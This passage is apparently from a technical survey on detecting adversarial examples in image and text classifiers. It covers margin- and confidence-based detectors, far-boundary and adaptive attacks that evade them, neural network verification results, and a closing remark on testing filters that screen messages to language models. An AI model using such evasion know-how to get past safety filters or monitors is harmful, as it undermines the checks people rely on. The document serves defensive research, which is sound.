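1. Run up to ten gradient steps away from the predicted class, staying within an L2 distance of ε, and call the result z′.
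2. Let q(z) be the margin at z and q(z′) the margin of the same class at z′. The second is negative if another class now has the highest score.
3. Estimate how fast the margin can change: L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 × ε).
4. Flag z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 × L′ × ε.

Substituting L′ into the last step gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an image exactly when the short search finds a point within ε where another class wins or ties. Its false positive rate is an attack-based estimate of the fraction of clean images that lie near the decision boundary.

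That estimate is high for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector caught every successful example from an iterative gradient attack at each of four radii:

| L2 radius | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% |

Many of these false positives are due to the classifier. Adversarially training it cut the false positive rate of the second, more elaborate detector at a radius of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On ImageNet, with a larger network and a radius of 0.1, the same detector flagged only 3.6% of clean images and caught every attack in the test.

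The paper also proves a limit on the margin an adversarial example can have when it is close to the original input. If the class scores change at a rate of at most L, an adversarial example within radius ε of x has a margin of at most √2 × L × ε − q(x), where q(x) is the clean margin. With L = 1, a radius of 0.3 and a clean margin of 0.2, the limit is about 0.22. For a network built to guarantee L = 1, a detector based on this limit provably catches every adversarial example within the radius, but it also flagged 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.3. Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so an attacker can often produce a confident wrong answer with a small change to the input.

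Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their detectors against attacks that maximize the margin of the wrong class. None got past either detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. High confidence in the wrong class gives an attack limited help against a detector that measures input distance, because the right class is still within ε of the adversarial input. A more direct attack would be to find points from which the ten-step search fails.

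### Why confidence works as a shortcut

Many detectors rely on the probability gap or something closely related to it. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, explain why this works on some attacks. They measure the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input, treating the predicted class as correct. With two classes, the length of this gradient is (1 − p) times that of the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the predicted class. If the margin is equally steep at two inputs, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.99, the loss gradient is 50 times larger at the first.

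Attacks that minimize the L2 distance tend to stop where p is low, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their images had much larger gradients than clean images. Attacks that only limit the L-infinity distance don't have to stop there. The gradients of their images overlapped with those of clean images, so the researchers added another detector that takes the pixels as input.

The same reasoning still appears in new detectors. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across an image and average the classifier's uncertainty over all the positions. Attacked images produce greater uncertainty, which they attribute to these images being close to decision boundaries. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 62% in most tests and reached 96.5% in the best one. If their explanation is right, accuracy should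 fall on attacked images that are far from the boundary.

### Far-boundary tests for text

Attacks on text often change one word or character at a time and stop when the classifier's answer flips. Yin and colleagues examined which of the resulting texts were caught by RDE, an existing detector that flags a text if its internal representation is unusual for the predicted class. The texts RDE caught tended to have smaller probability gaps than those it missed.

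They therefore let the attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 for one dataset. With these thresholds, the classifier's average confidence was about the same on attacked and clean texts. The datasets cover film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AGNews) and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Two of the four attacks replace words, and the other two change characters.

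The extra changes barely affected the film reviews' meaning or increased grammatical errors. On a five-point scale for how well the altered reviews kept their meaning, people rated the ordinary attacks 3.96 and the far-boundary ones 3.90.

The new detector, also called ADDMU, combines two measures of uncertainty:

- It runs the classifier ten times with a random fifth of its internal units switched off and measures how much the class probabilities vary.
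- It hides random words in copies of the text and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls, on average.

It then compares both values with those for clean texts and combines the results into one score. The score can reveal an unstable answer even when the classifier is confident on the original text.

The table averages the published results for BERT, a widely used language model, over all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. TPR is measured at a 10% FPR. The confidence detector flags texts for which BERT's highest class probability is low, DIST compares a text's distances to training examples of each class, and the perplexity detector flags wording to which another language model assigns low probability.

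| Detector | TPR, ordinary | TPR, far-boundary | AUC, ordinary | AUC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.4% | 46.8% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| RDE | 63.6% | 45.2% | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| DIST | 64.1% | 44.6% | 0.856 | 0.809 |
| Perplexity | 41.3% | 44.0% | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| ADDMU | 73.5% | 65.8% | 0.907 | 0.889 |

The three detectors tied most closely to the boundary lost 18 to 20 percentage points of TPR but only about 0.04 to 0.06 of AUC. The perplexity detector, which doesn't use the classifier, improved slightly. This supports the idea that the older detectors relied partly on closeness to the boundary. But they still caught far more attacks than the 10% expected from guessing, so they also detected something else.

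Part of ADDMU's lead may come from the experimental set-up. The researchers tuned ADDMU and DIST on attacked validation texts, while RDE kept its published settings. The far-boundary attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about ADDMU could look for texts on which both kinds of uncertainty are low.

Some of the texts ADDMU missed weren't adversarial examples, because the attack had reversed their true sentiment and the classifier's new answer was right. These texts had crossed the true boundary as well as the classifier's. In one film review, for example, an attack changed "bright" to "bad". For one word-replacement attack on these reviews, people judged that the sentiment had reversed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it caught. Removing the reversed texts from both groups would raise its TPR on that attack from 45.9% to about 65%.

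### Were the older detectors worse than guessing?

Yin and colleagues state that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They base this on F1 scores below 50 for RDE and DIST. They treat 50 as the score for guessing, but that baseline doesn't match their test.

When half of the test inputs are adversarial, F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR). If a detector flags inputs at random, its TPR equals its FPR. Its F1 is 50% if it flags half of all inputs, and 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, at the 10% FPR used in the tests. Flagging every input would give 67%, so an uninformative detector can score above 50%.

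On far-boundary film reviews from one attack, RDE had an F1 of 45.0% and a TPR of 31.9%, more than three times the TPR expected from guessing at the same FPR. Across the far-boundary tests, the AUCs of RDE and DIST ranged from 0.629 to 0.925, all above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The confidence detector had the worst result in the comparison. It caught 10.2% of one attack's texts on SNLI and had an F1 of 17.0%, which is about as good as guessing.

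Image attacks can push a confidence detector well below chance. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Unlike the text attacks, PGD keeps raising the classifier's error after the predicted class has changed. The confidence detector's AUC was 0.370 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest radius, the detector scored the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one in nearly 98% of pairs.

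Reversing the detector to flag unusually high confidence would give an AUC of 0.977 on those images. But an attacker could then stop at an ordinary level of confidence, as the far-boundary text attacks did.

### Stability under small changes

If confidence is misleading, a detector can instead check whether the classifier gives the same answer after harmless changes to the image. Kalita and Singh rotated each image by two degrees, adjusted its brightness and contrast, blurred it slightly, added noise and compressed it. Their consistency score falls when these changes alter the classifier's answer or confidence. Its AUC against the same PGD attacks was 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726. A measure of how far the changes moved the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer did better, with AUCs between 0.888 and 0.936.

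They then attacked four of the classifiers with an adaptive attack that also rewards stability. At a radius of 4/255, a moderate reward reduced the consistency score's AUC from 0.81 to 0.67, while the attack still changed the answer on 70% of images. A stronger reward reduced the AUC to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks then changed the answer. In this test, the attack rarely produced images that both fooled the classifier and looked stable. The researchers didn't try other adaptive objectives, so a better attack might do so more often.

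Some recent work tests detectors on confident attacks, but researchers acknowledge the problem more often than they use a shared test for it. Boughdiri and colleagues note that early confidence-based detectors assume attacks lower confidence, and that adaptive attacks can avoid lowering it. *ADDMU* sets a minimum probability for the wrong class, which would be easy to do for images too.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters CIFAR-10 images until they look like pure noise, while the classifier keeps its original answer with a confidence of about 1.0. The changes are far too large for these to be adversarial examples in the usual sense, but the images test whether a detector relies on confidence or familiar features. A detector that compares the direction of an image's features with that of training images' features flagged none of them. One that also accounts for how the features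 normally vary together flagged all of them, until an adaptive attack cut its detection rate to zero.

### Real images are also close to the boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) treat closeness as a sign that an image is genuine. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, they argue that real images have a small input distance to almost any wrong class, but that random noise rarely finds those classes. The errors are near but sparse, as in the 784-number example from the previous section. Their detector checks for both properties:

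- The noise test adds random noise and flags the image if the class probabilities change too much.
- The step test runs a gradient attack on the image and flags it if changing the answer takes too many steps.

An ordinary attack that stops just past the boundary fails the noise test, because a little noise can restore the original answer. An attacker can pass that test by moving the image deeper into the wrong class, but then the step test needs more steps to move it out of that class. To evade the detector, the attacker must find an image that keeps its label under noise and is still close to other classes.

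The researchers attacked both tests together on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel by up to 0.1. The attack's step size affected which test it evaded. With small steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of PGD images and the step test for a chosen class caught 20.5%. With large steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step test caught 72.4%. The combined detector caught at least 49% in every setting, while *Feature Squeezing* caught almost none.

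These rates came with a 20% false positive rate. At a 10% false positive rate, the worst detection rate was 26.4%, and a better attack could lower detection at either setting. The approach also depends on the data. The CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and the researchers say CIFAR-10 images lie farther from the decision boundary. They advise against using the detector where its two assumptions fail.

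Yu and colleagues' results seem to contradict detectors that flag inputs close to the decision boundary because the two approaches measure closeness differently. Yu and colleagues count gradient steps, which reflect distance to the boundary in input space, while the older text detectors respond mainly to the probability gap. A clean image can have both a tiny input distance and a large probability gap.

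### Closeness to the true boundary

True-label distance describes how hard an input is, regardless of the classifier. It is difficult to measure in photographs because no formula gives the correct label for an altered photograph. Kindermans and Staats avoided this problem by generating images of curves and asking whether each curve crosses itself. A few numbers determine each curve, so a program can change them and compute the new correct label.

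They trained a classifier on about 66 million of these images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. To estimate an image's true-label distance, they made increasingly large changes to the underlying numbers and recorded the smallest change that altered the right answer. About 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of misclassified images. Many of these errors are excusable, because people also find it hard to see whether the curves cross.

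Images near the true boundary were much more likely to be misclassified, but the classifier still got most of them right. Given the two shares and an error rate of 1.25%, it must have got roughly one in ten of these very close images wrong. A detector that flagged all of them would catch about half of the classifier's errors on clean images, but would also discard eight or nine correct answers for each error it caught.

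A detector that recognises only closeness to the true boundary would be little use against ordinary attacks. Changing the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The errors were spread across easy and hard images alike, so most were far from the true boundary. Restricting the attack to changes in the curve itself kept accuracy at 94.8%, and the errors were again closer to the true boundary than ordinary images were. After the classifier was trained with pixel noise, the images still vulnerable to pixel attacks were also mainly difficult ones.

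The curves make true-label distance measurable, but they are much simpler than photographs. The experiment shows that clean errors and adversarial examples can occur in different places, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other data.

### Should flagging a clean error count against a detector?

Detectors that respond to uncertainty often flag clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 clean inputs wrong, and a detector flags 40 of those and 19 of the other 950. If every flagged clean input counts as a false alarm, the FPR is 59 out of 1,000, or 5.9%. If the FPR is measured only on inputs the classifier gets right, it is 19 out of 950, or 2%.

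Robust risk with detection counts a misclassified input as a failure whether or not the detector flags it, while the near-false-positive fraction leaves out the flagged ones.

Whether a detector should flag clean inputs that the model misclassifies depends on how its alarms are used. Flagging them is useful if an alarm only leads the system to withhold an answer or send the input to a person. If the operator treats alarms as evidence of an attack, these flags are false alarms. A detector can be good at finding errors and bad at finding attacks. In Kalita and Singh's tests, confidence separated right from wrong answers on clean images with an AUC of 0.920, better than the consistency score's 0.904, but it was far worse than chance at finding PGD attacks.

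Researchers can avoid choosing between the two by reporting separate flag rates for correctly classified clean inputs, misclassified clean inputs and successful attacks. Also reporting the flag rate on examples far from the decision boundary would help show whether the detector recognises attacks or mostly flags uncertain answers.

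## Can near-error counts be computed for the models in use?

Joosse got a definite answer for all 200 images because the networks were tiny and the radius was only 0.002. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2021, and the best ones now settle most of the questions in standard tests on image classifiers with a few million parameters. They still leave some inputs undecided, so for most larger networks the near-false-negative fraction has to be reported as a range.

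### Why an exact count is hard

Each ReLU can double the number of cases a solver must consider, so the 300 ReLUs in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

The general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows the connection by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might require "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 or 1. A ReLU that receives c − a − b outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise. The expression x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractions. Any solver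 that finds an input meeting all these conditions has solved the puzzle.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real queries are much easier. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the 2026 contest, the largest with 100 variables. Three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance checks, some of which originally took days, within a limit of about two minutes per check.

Like Reluplex, the best tools compute limits first and split ReLUs only when necessary. They carry the limits through the network layer by layer. If a ReLU's weighted sum lies between −1 and 3, its output never exceeds the straight line 0.75 × (sum + 1). This line is easy to compute with but loose. When the sum is 0, the true output is 0 but the line allows up to 0.75. Each split tightens the limits, and a GPU can process many of the resulting cases at once.

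### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 contest, which had 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both, and in the 2026 main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94%). Vibecheck, which was built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

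The table gives the winner's 2026 results on five sets of image classifiers. "Proved" means no allowed change causes an error, and "broken" means the tool found one that does. None of these checks includes a detector.

| Classifiers | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three datasets | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
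| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 100 to 150 times as many parameters as Joosse's classifier, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The tool settled every check on VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, partly because some checks let only one pixel change. More than a third of the checks on the transformers remained undecided, though these networks are tiny, with two or three layers.

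Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. A false proof would be hard to notice on the transformer benchmark because it excludes most images with known errors. The CIFAR-100 set also excludes images that a simple method could verify. The shares in the table therefore describe difficult checks and don't estimate how many ordinary test images lie near an error.

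A better source for that is a study, also included by Ladner and colleagues, that ran α,β-CROWN on every test image for six classifiers. Each check had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of 60,000 timed out. The timeouts alone would take one machine almost 35 days. The timeout rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between classifiers, and it was lower for the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for a radius of 8/255 than for those trained for 2/255. Training can make a network easier to verify, so a larger radius doesn't always mean more timeouts.

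The networks that are easier to verify are less accurate. The two classifiers trained for 8/255 get only 57% to 58% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 93.6% for the most robust classifier on Bunzel's list at the same radius. People are more likely to use the accurate networks, which are harder to verify.

### Adding the detector

No benchmark in the 2026 contest combines a classifier with an adversarial example detector. Joosse used Marabou on such a combination in 2021, and Baharlouei and colleagues verified networks with built-in detection classes.

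Joined networks are nevertheless routine in the contest. One benchmark connects an image generator to a network that evaluates its images, and another connects a generator to a digit classifier. A new version of the contest's file format lets one query refer to several networks. A researcher could therefore use a current verifier to search for a point where a wrong class scores higher than the right one and the detector's score stays below its threshold.

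Computing near-error counts works best if the detector is an ordinary network. Some detectors, like the Lipschitz-margin detector, run a search on each input, and others, like *ADDMU*, use random choices. A query for these detectors would have to represent every search step or every random choice, which would make it far larger.

If a proof about the classifier alone shows that no point within the radius is misclassified, no detector can have a false negative there. One of the six classifiers gets 83.54% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of the images have no misclassified point within 2/255. The near-false-negative fraction on that test set is therefore at most 33.96% for any detector. Only the remaining 3,396 images need a query that includes the detector.

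### Reporting a range

Successful attacks set the lower end of the range and proofs set the upper end. An input that neither settles is undecided.

Suppose a researcher tests 200 inputs. An adaptive attack finds a false negative near 120 of them, a verifier proves that 30 have none nearby, and the other 50 remain undecided. The fraction of inputs with a false negative nearby is then between 60% (120/200), if none of the undecided inputs has one, and 85% (170/200), if all of them do.

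Leaving out the undecided inputs would give 120/150, or 80%. That is a good estimate only if the undecided inputs resemble the others, which is doubtful because both the attack and the verifier failed on them.

This range applies only to the sampled inputs. With 200 randomly chosen inputs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 53% to 67%, and the one around 85% from about 79% to 89%. The fraction for all inputs of the same kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

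The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. If the researcher tested 20,000 inputs and got the same proportions, the sampling error would shrink to less than one percentage point, but the gap between 60% and 85% would remain. Running the verifier longer on the original 200 inputs until it settled all 50 undecided cases would close that gap, with the sampling error still about six points in either direction. Reporting the three counts separately lets readers see which remedy would help more.

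Wide ranges also make detectors hard to rank. If one detector's fraction is between 60% and 85% and another's is between 70% and 75%, either could be better. Testing both on the same inputs gives some evidence, because the researcher can count the inputs that are provably safe with one detector but successfully attacked with the other.

### Which end of the range is more reliable

Finding errors often takes less computation than proving that there are none. The 2026 contest included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds once, without splitting any ReLUs. On the CIFAR-100 checks, it found errors near 33 images, as many as the winner, but proved none of the others safe. Its results put the share of images near an error between 16.5% and 100%. The winner's 127 proofs lowered the upper bound to 36.5%.

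PGD doesn't always work this well. Another benchmark contains planted errors that are hard for gradient attacks to find. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A lower limit based on a standard attack can therefore be far too low. A verifier can raise that limit and also reduce the upper limit.

The lower limit is easier to check. The contest's organizers run each reported error through the original network, using a fixed version of the software. The input must lie within the allowed region, with no tolerance. They accept a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 in the output, but an error that counts only because of this tolerance can't overturn another tool's proof.

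A proof can't be checked so simply. Tools are penalized when another tool finds a valid error that they had ruled out, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds the error. The winner had one incorrect result in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Incorrect results also include reported errors without a valid example. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, running a second, independent verifier on the inputs that the first declared safe would make the upper limit more trustworthy.

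### Flagging whatever cannot be certified

A verifier can also serve as the detector. Under a rule Wong and Kolter proposed in 2018, the system returns the classifier's output if the verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same class to every point within ε of the received input. Otherwise, the system flags the input.

Suppose an attacker starts from a correctly classified input x and moves it to a misclassified point z within ε. Then x is also within ε of z, and the classifier gives the two points different classes. No valid proof of robustness within ε can exist for z, so the system flags it. A weak proof method fails on more clean inputs and so raises more false alarms, but it never misses such an attack.

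The guarantee covers only inputs that the classifier gets right when they are clean. If a misclassified clean input is far from the decision boundary, the system certifies the wrong answer and accepts the input. The near-false-negative fraction can therefore be above zero but can't exceed the clean error.

The false alarms include every clean input within ε of the decision boundary and every other input that the program fails to certify. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.54% accuracy, the rule would let through correct answers on 66.04% of clean images at a radius of 2/255. For a comparable classifier with 57.19% accuracy, it would let through correct answers on 35.49% at a radius of 8/255. Computing these figures also takes up to 1,000 seconds per image, far too slow for most uses.

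Tramèr's slow detector searches only half the radius, so it raises fewer false alarms but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a clean input is 0.1 from the boundary and ε is 0.4. An attacker can move it to a point 0.3 beyond the boundary. A search within 0.2 of that point finds only the wrong class, so the detector accepts the wrong answer. Wong and Kolter's rule searches the full 0.4, so it reaches the boundary and flags the attack. Robust risk with detection already counts this input as a failure for Tramèr's detector, because the detector flags it even before the attack.

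Some networks allow much faster proofs. If the class scores can't change faster than a known rate L, a single run gives the certified L2 radius, which is the margin divided by √2L. In their work on the Lipschitz-margin detector, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on two such networks, SortNet and CRM, and also applied their own margin test to SortNet. All three methods caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10, and the table shows the share of clean images each one flagged.

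| L2 radius | SortNet, certified radius | CRM, certified radius | SortNet, margin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 68.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 96.0% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |

On SortNet, the margin test and the certified-radius test are algebraically the same, even though the margin test appears to halve the false alarms at small radii. The margin test ideally uses the margin of the original clean image, which isn't available to a detector, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with zero. The test then flags an image if its margin is below √2 × L × ε, which is exactly when its certified radius is below ε. The difference in the table must therefore come from the constants or from how each method calculates the radius, and doesn't show that one rule is better.

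The certificate must also apply to the classifier whose answer the system uses. Randomized smoothing, another way to get certificates, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. When Zhang and colleagues flagged ImageNet images whose certified radius was below 0.1, they caught only 34% of attacks on the underlying classifier and flagged 17% of clean images. A likely reason for the misses is that the vote can be right and provably stable on an image that fools the underlying classifier.

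### The Lipschitz-margin detector on ordinary networks

On ordinary networks, the October 2026 detector has to estimate L from its short search. The table gives the false positive rates of the detector's simpler version, which caught at least 97% of successful attacks in every test shown. LeNet-5 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| L2 radius | MNIST, LeNet-5 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
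|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | – | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 17.0% | 54.8% | 25.0% |
| 2.0 | 47.0% | – | – |

The same L2 radius allows a much smaller change per value on ImageNet than on MNIST. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness step (1/255) gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. With ResNet-50, the detector therefore rejects more than half of clean images before its radius covers a one-step change to every value. On MNIST, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of about nine steps in every pixel.

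Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. The full guarantee requires a known L. With an estimate L′, a proof covers only some attacked images. Only experiments support any detection beyond those images.

The middle level needs careful reading. For a clean image x and an adversarial example x̂ made from it, the proof for the simpler detector requires L′ to be at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2 × the distance between x̂ and x),

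where q is the margin of the predicted class at each image. If the margins are 0.3 and 0.5 and the distance is 0.1, L* is about 5.7. An estimate of 6 would satisfy the condition. With an estimate of 5 the detector might still flag the image, but without a proof.

On MNIST, the simpler detector flagged and certified 92% to 98% of successful attacks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it certified only 20% to 43%, while the more elaborate detector certified 64% to 80%. Running several searches and keeping the largest estimate raised the share to at least 99.5% on MNIST and by up to 66 percentage points on ImageNet. This added at most 7.3 points to the false positive rate and made detection about two to three times slower. Even then, the simpler detector took less than half a second per ImageNet image.

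These percentages don't give an upper limit on the near-false-negative fraction, because the condition applies to one adversarial example at a time. Certifying 80% of the attacks in a test doesn't mean that 80% of the clean images have no undetected error nearby. A researcher who already has an adversarial example can run the detector on it instead of checking the condition. An operator can't check the condition on a submitted image, because the formula for L* uses the original clean image. Only the version with a known L rules out errors that no attack has found.

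### The prime-quantization detector

The other October 2026 detector, from *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compares two representations of an image. One consists of values from inside the classifier. To produce the other, the detector processes each pixel as follows:

1. Multiply the pixel value by a power of ten and drop the fraction, so that 0.38 becomes 38.
2. Round the result to the prime number below or above it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. Here the choice is 37 or 41.
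3. Divide by the same power of ten to get 0.37 or 0.41.

The detector then finds the closest reference images in each representation and checks how they are arranged. An attack should move the image towards another class inside the classifier while changing the rounded pixels much less regularly. A support vector machine uses six measures of this mismatch to determine whether to flag the image.

The first guarantee is that rounding removes any small enough change to a pixel. The limit is the distance from the whole number in step 1 to the nearest prime, divided by the power of ten. With four decimal digits, this limit is at most about 0.0018, less than half a brightness step, so most attacks exceed it.

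The stated guarantee also has a small error because it ignores the dropped fraction. A pixel of 0.409 becomes 40, which is 1 away from the prime 41, so the stated limit is 0.01. But adding only 0.005 gives 0.414, which becomes 41. If the secret bit selects the lower prime, the rounded value jumps from 0.37 to 0.41. A slightly smaller limit would fix this.

Further results give upper limits on how far apart an image's neighbours can be in each representation. These limits hold with high probability, under assumptions about how the values inside the classifier vary. Because both clean and attacked images have only upper limits, a higher limit for attacked images doesn't by itself prove that their neighbours are farther apart. *Provable Adversarial Detection* adds a theorem on the separation between the two cases and a limit on the misclassification rate of a simple threshold.

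An upper limit on the error rate is weaker than a proof that covers every point within a radius, because rare errors can still be close to most inputs.

### Text has no agreed radius

Before researchers can count nearby errors in text, they have to decide which rewordings are small, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Changing every pixel of a picture by a hundredth, by contrast, leaves its meaning intact.

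The contest's safeNLP benchmark uses examples to define the allowed region. It covers medical queries to a chatbot and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Another network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The allowed region for a sentence is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all its variants.

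The classifier that reads these numbers has only about 4,000 parameters. The two best tools settled all 1,080 checks, each within 20 seconds. They proved 418 boxes safe and found an error in the other 662, so the share of boxes with an error is known exactly, at 61.3%.

It is less clear what the 61.3% means for real sentences. Suppose two numbers represent each sentence, and one sentence has two variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence, so an error there may be harmless and make the count too high. A third variant at (2, 1) has the same meaning but lies outside the box, so a proof doesn't cover it, and the count can be too low because it misses errors there.

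Word replacement allows a more direct count, because the number of possible texts is finite. If a message has 20 words, each with five allowed substitutes, there are 4,851 versions with at most two words changed. Running the classifier and detector on all of them gives an exact count without a solver, however large the models are. With up to five changes there are about 52 million versions, which is too many for a large model but manageable for a small one. The count still depends on the list of substitutes, since some may reverse the meaning, as happened with the film reviews in *ADDMU*.

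For filters that screen messages to a language model, there may also be no clean input from which to measure a distance, because an attacker can write an entirely new message instead of altering a harmless one. Evaluators can still measure the share of ordinary messages that the filter wrongly blocks and the time skilled testers take to find a harmful message that it misses. The first measurement requires only a large sample of ordinary messages. The second is harder to interpret because, as with any failed attack, a long search doesn't prove that the filter is hard to evade.
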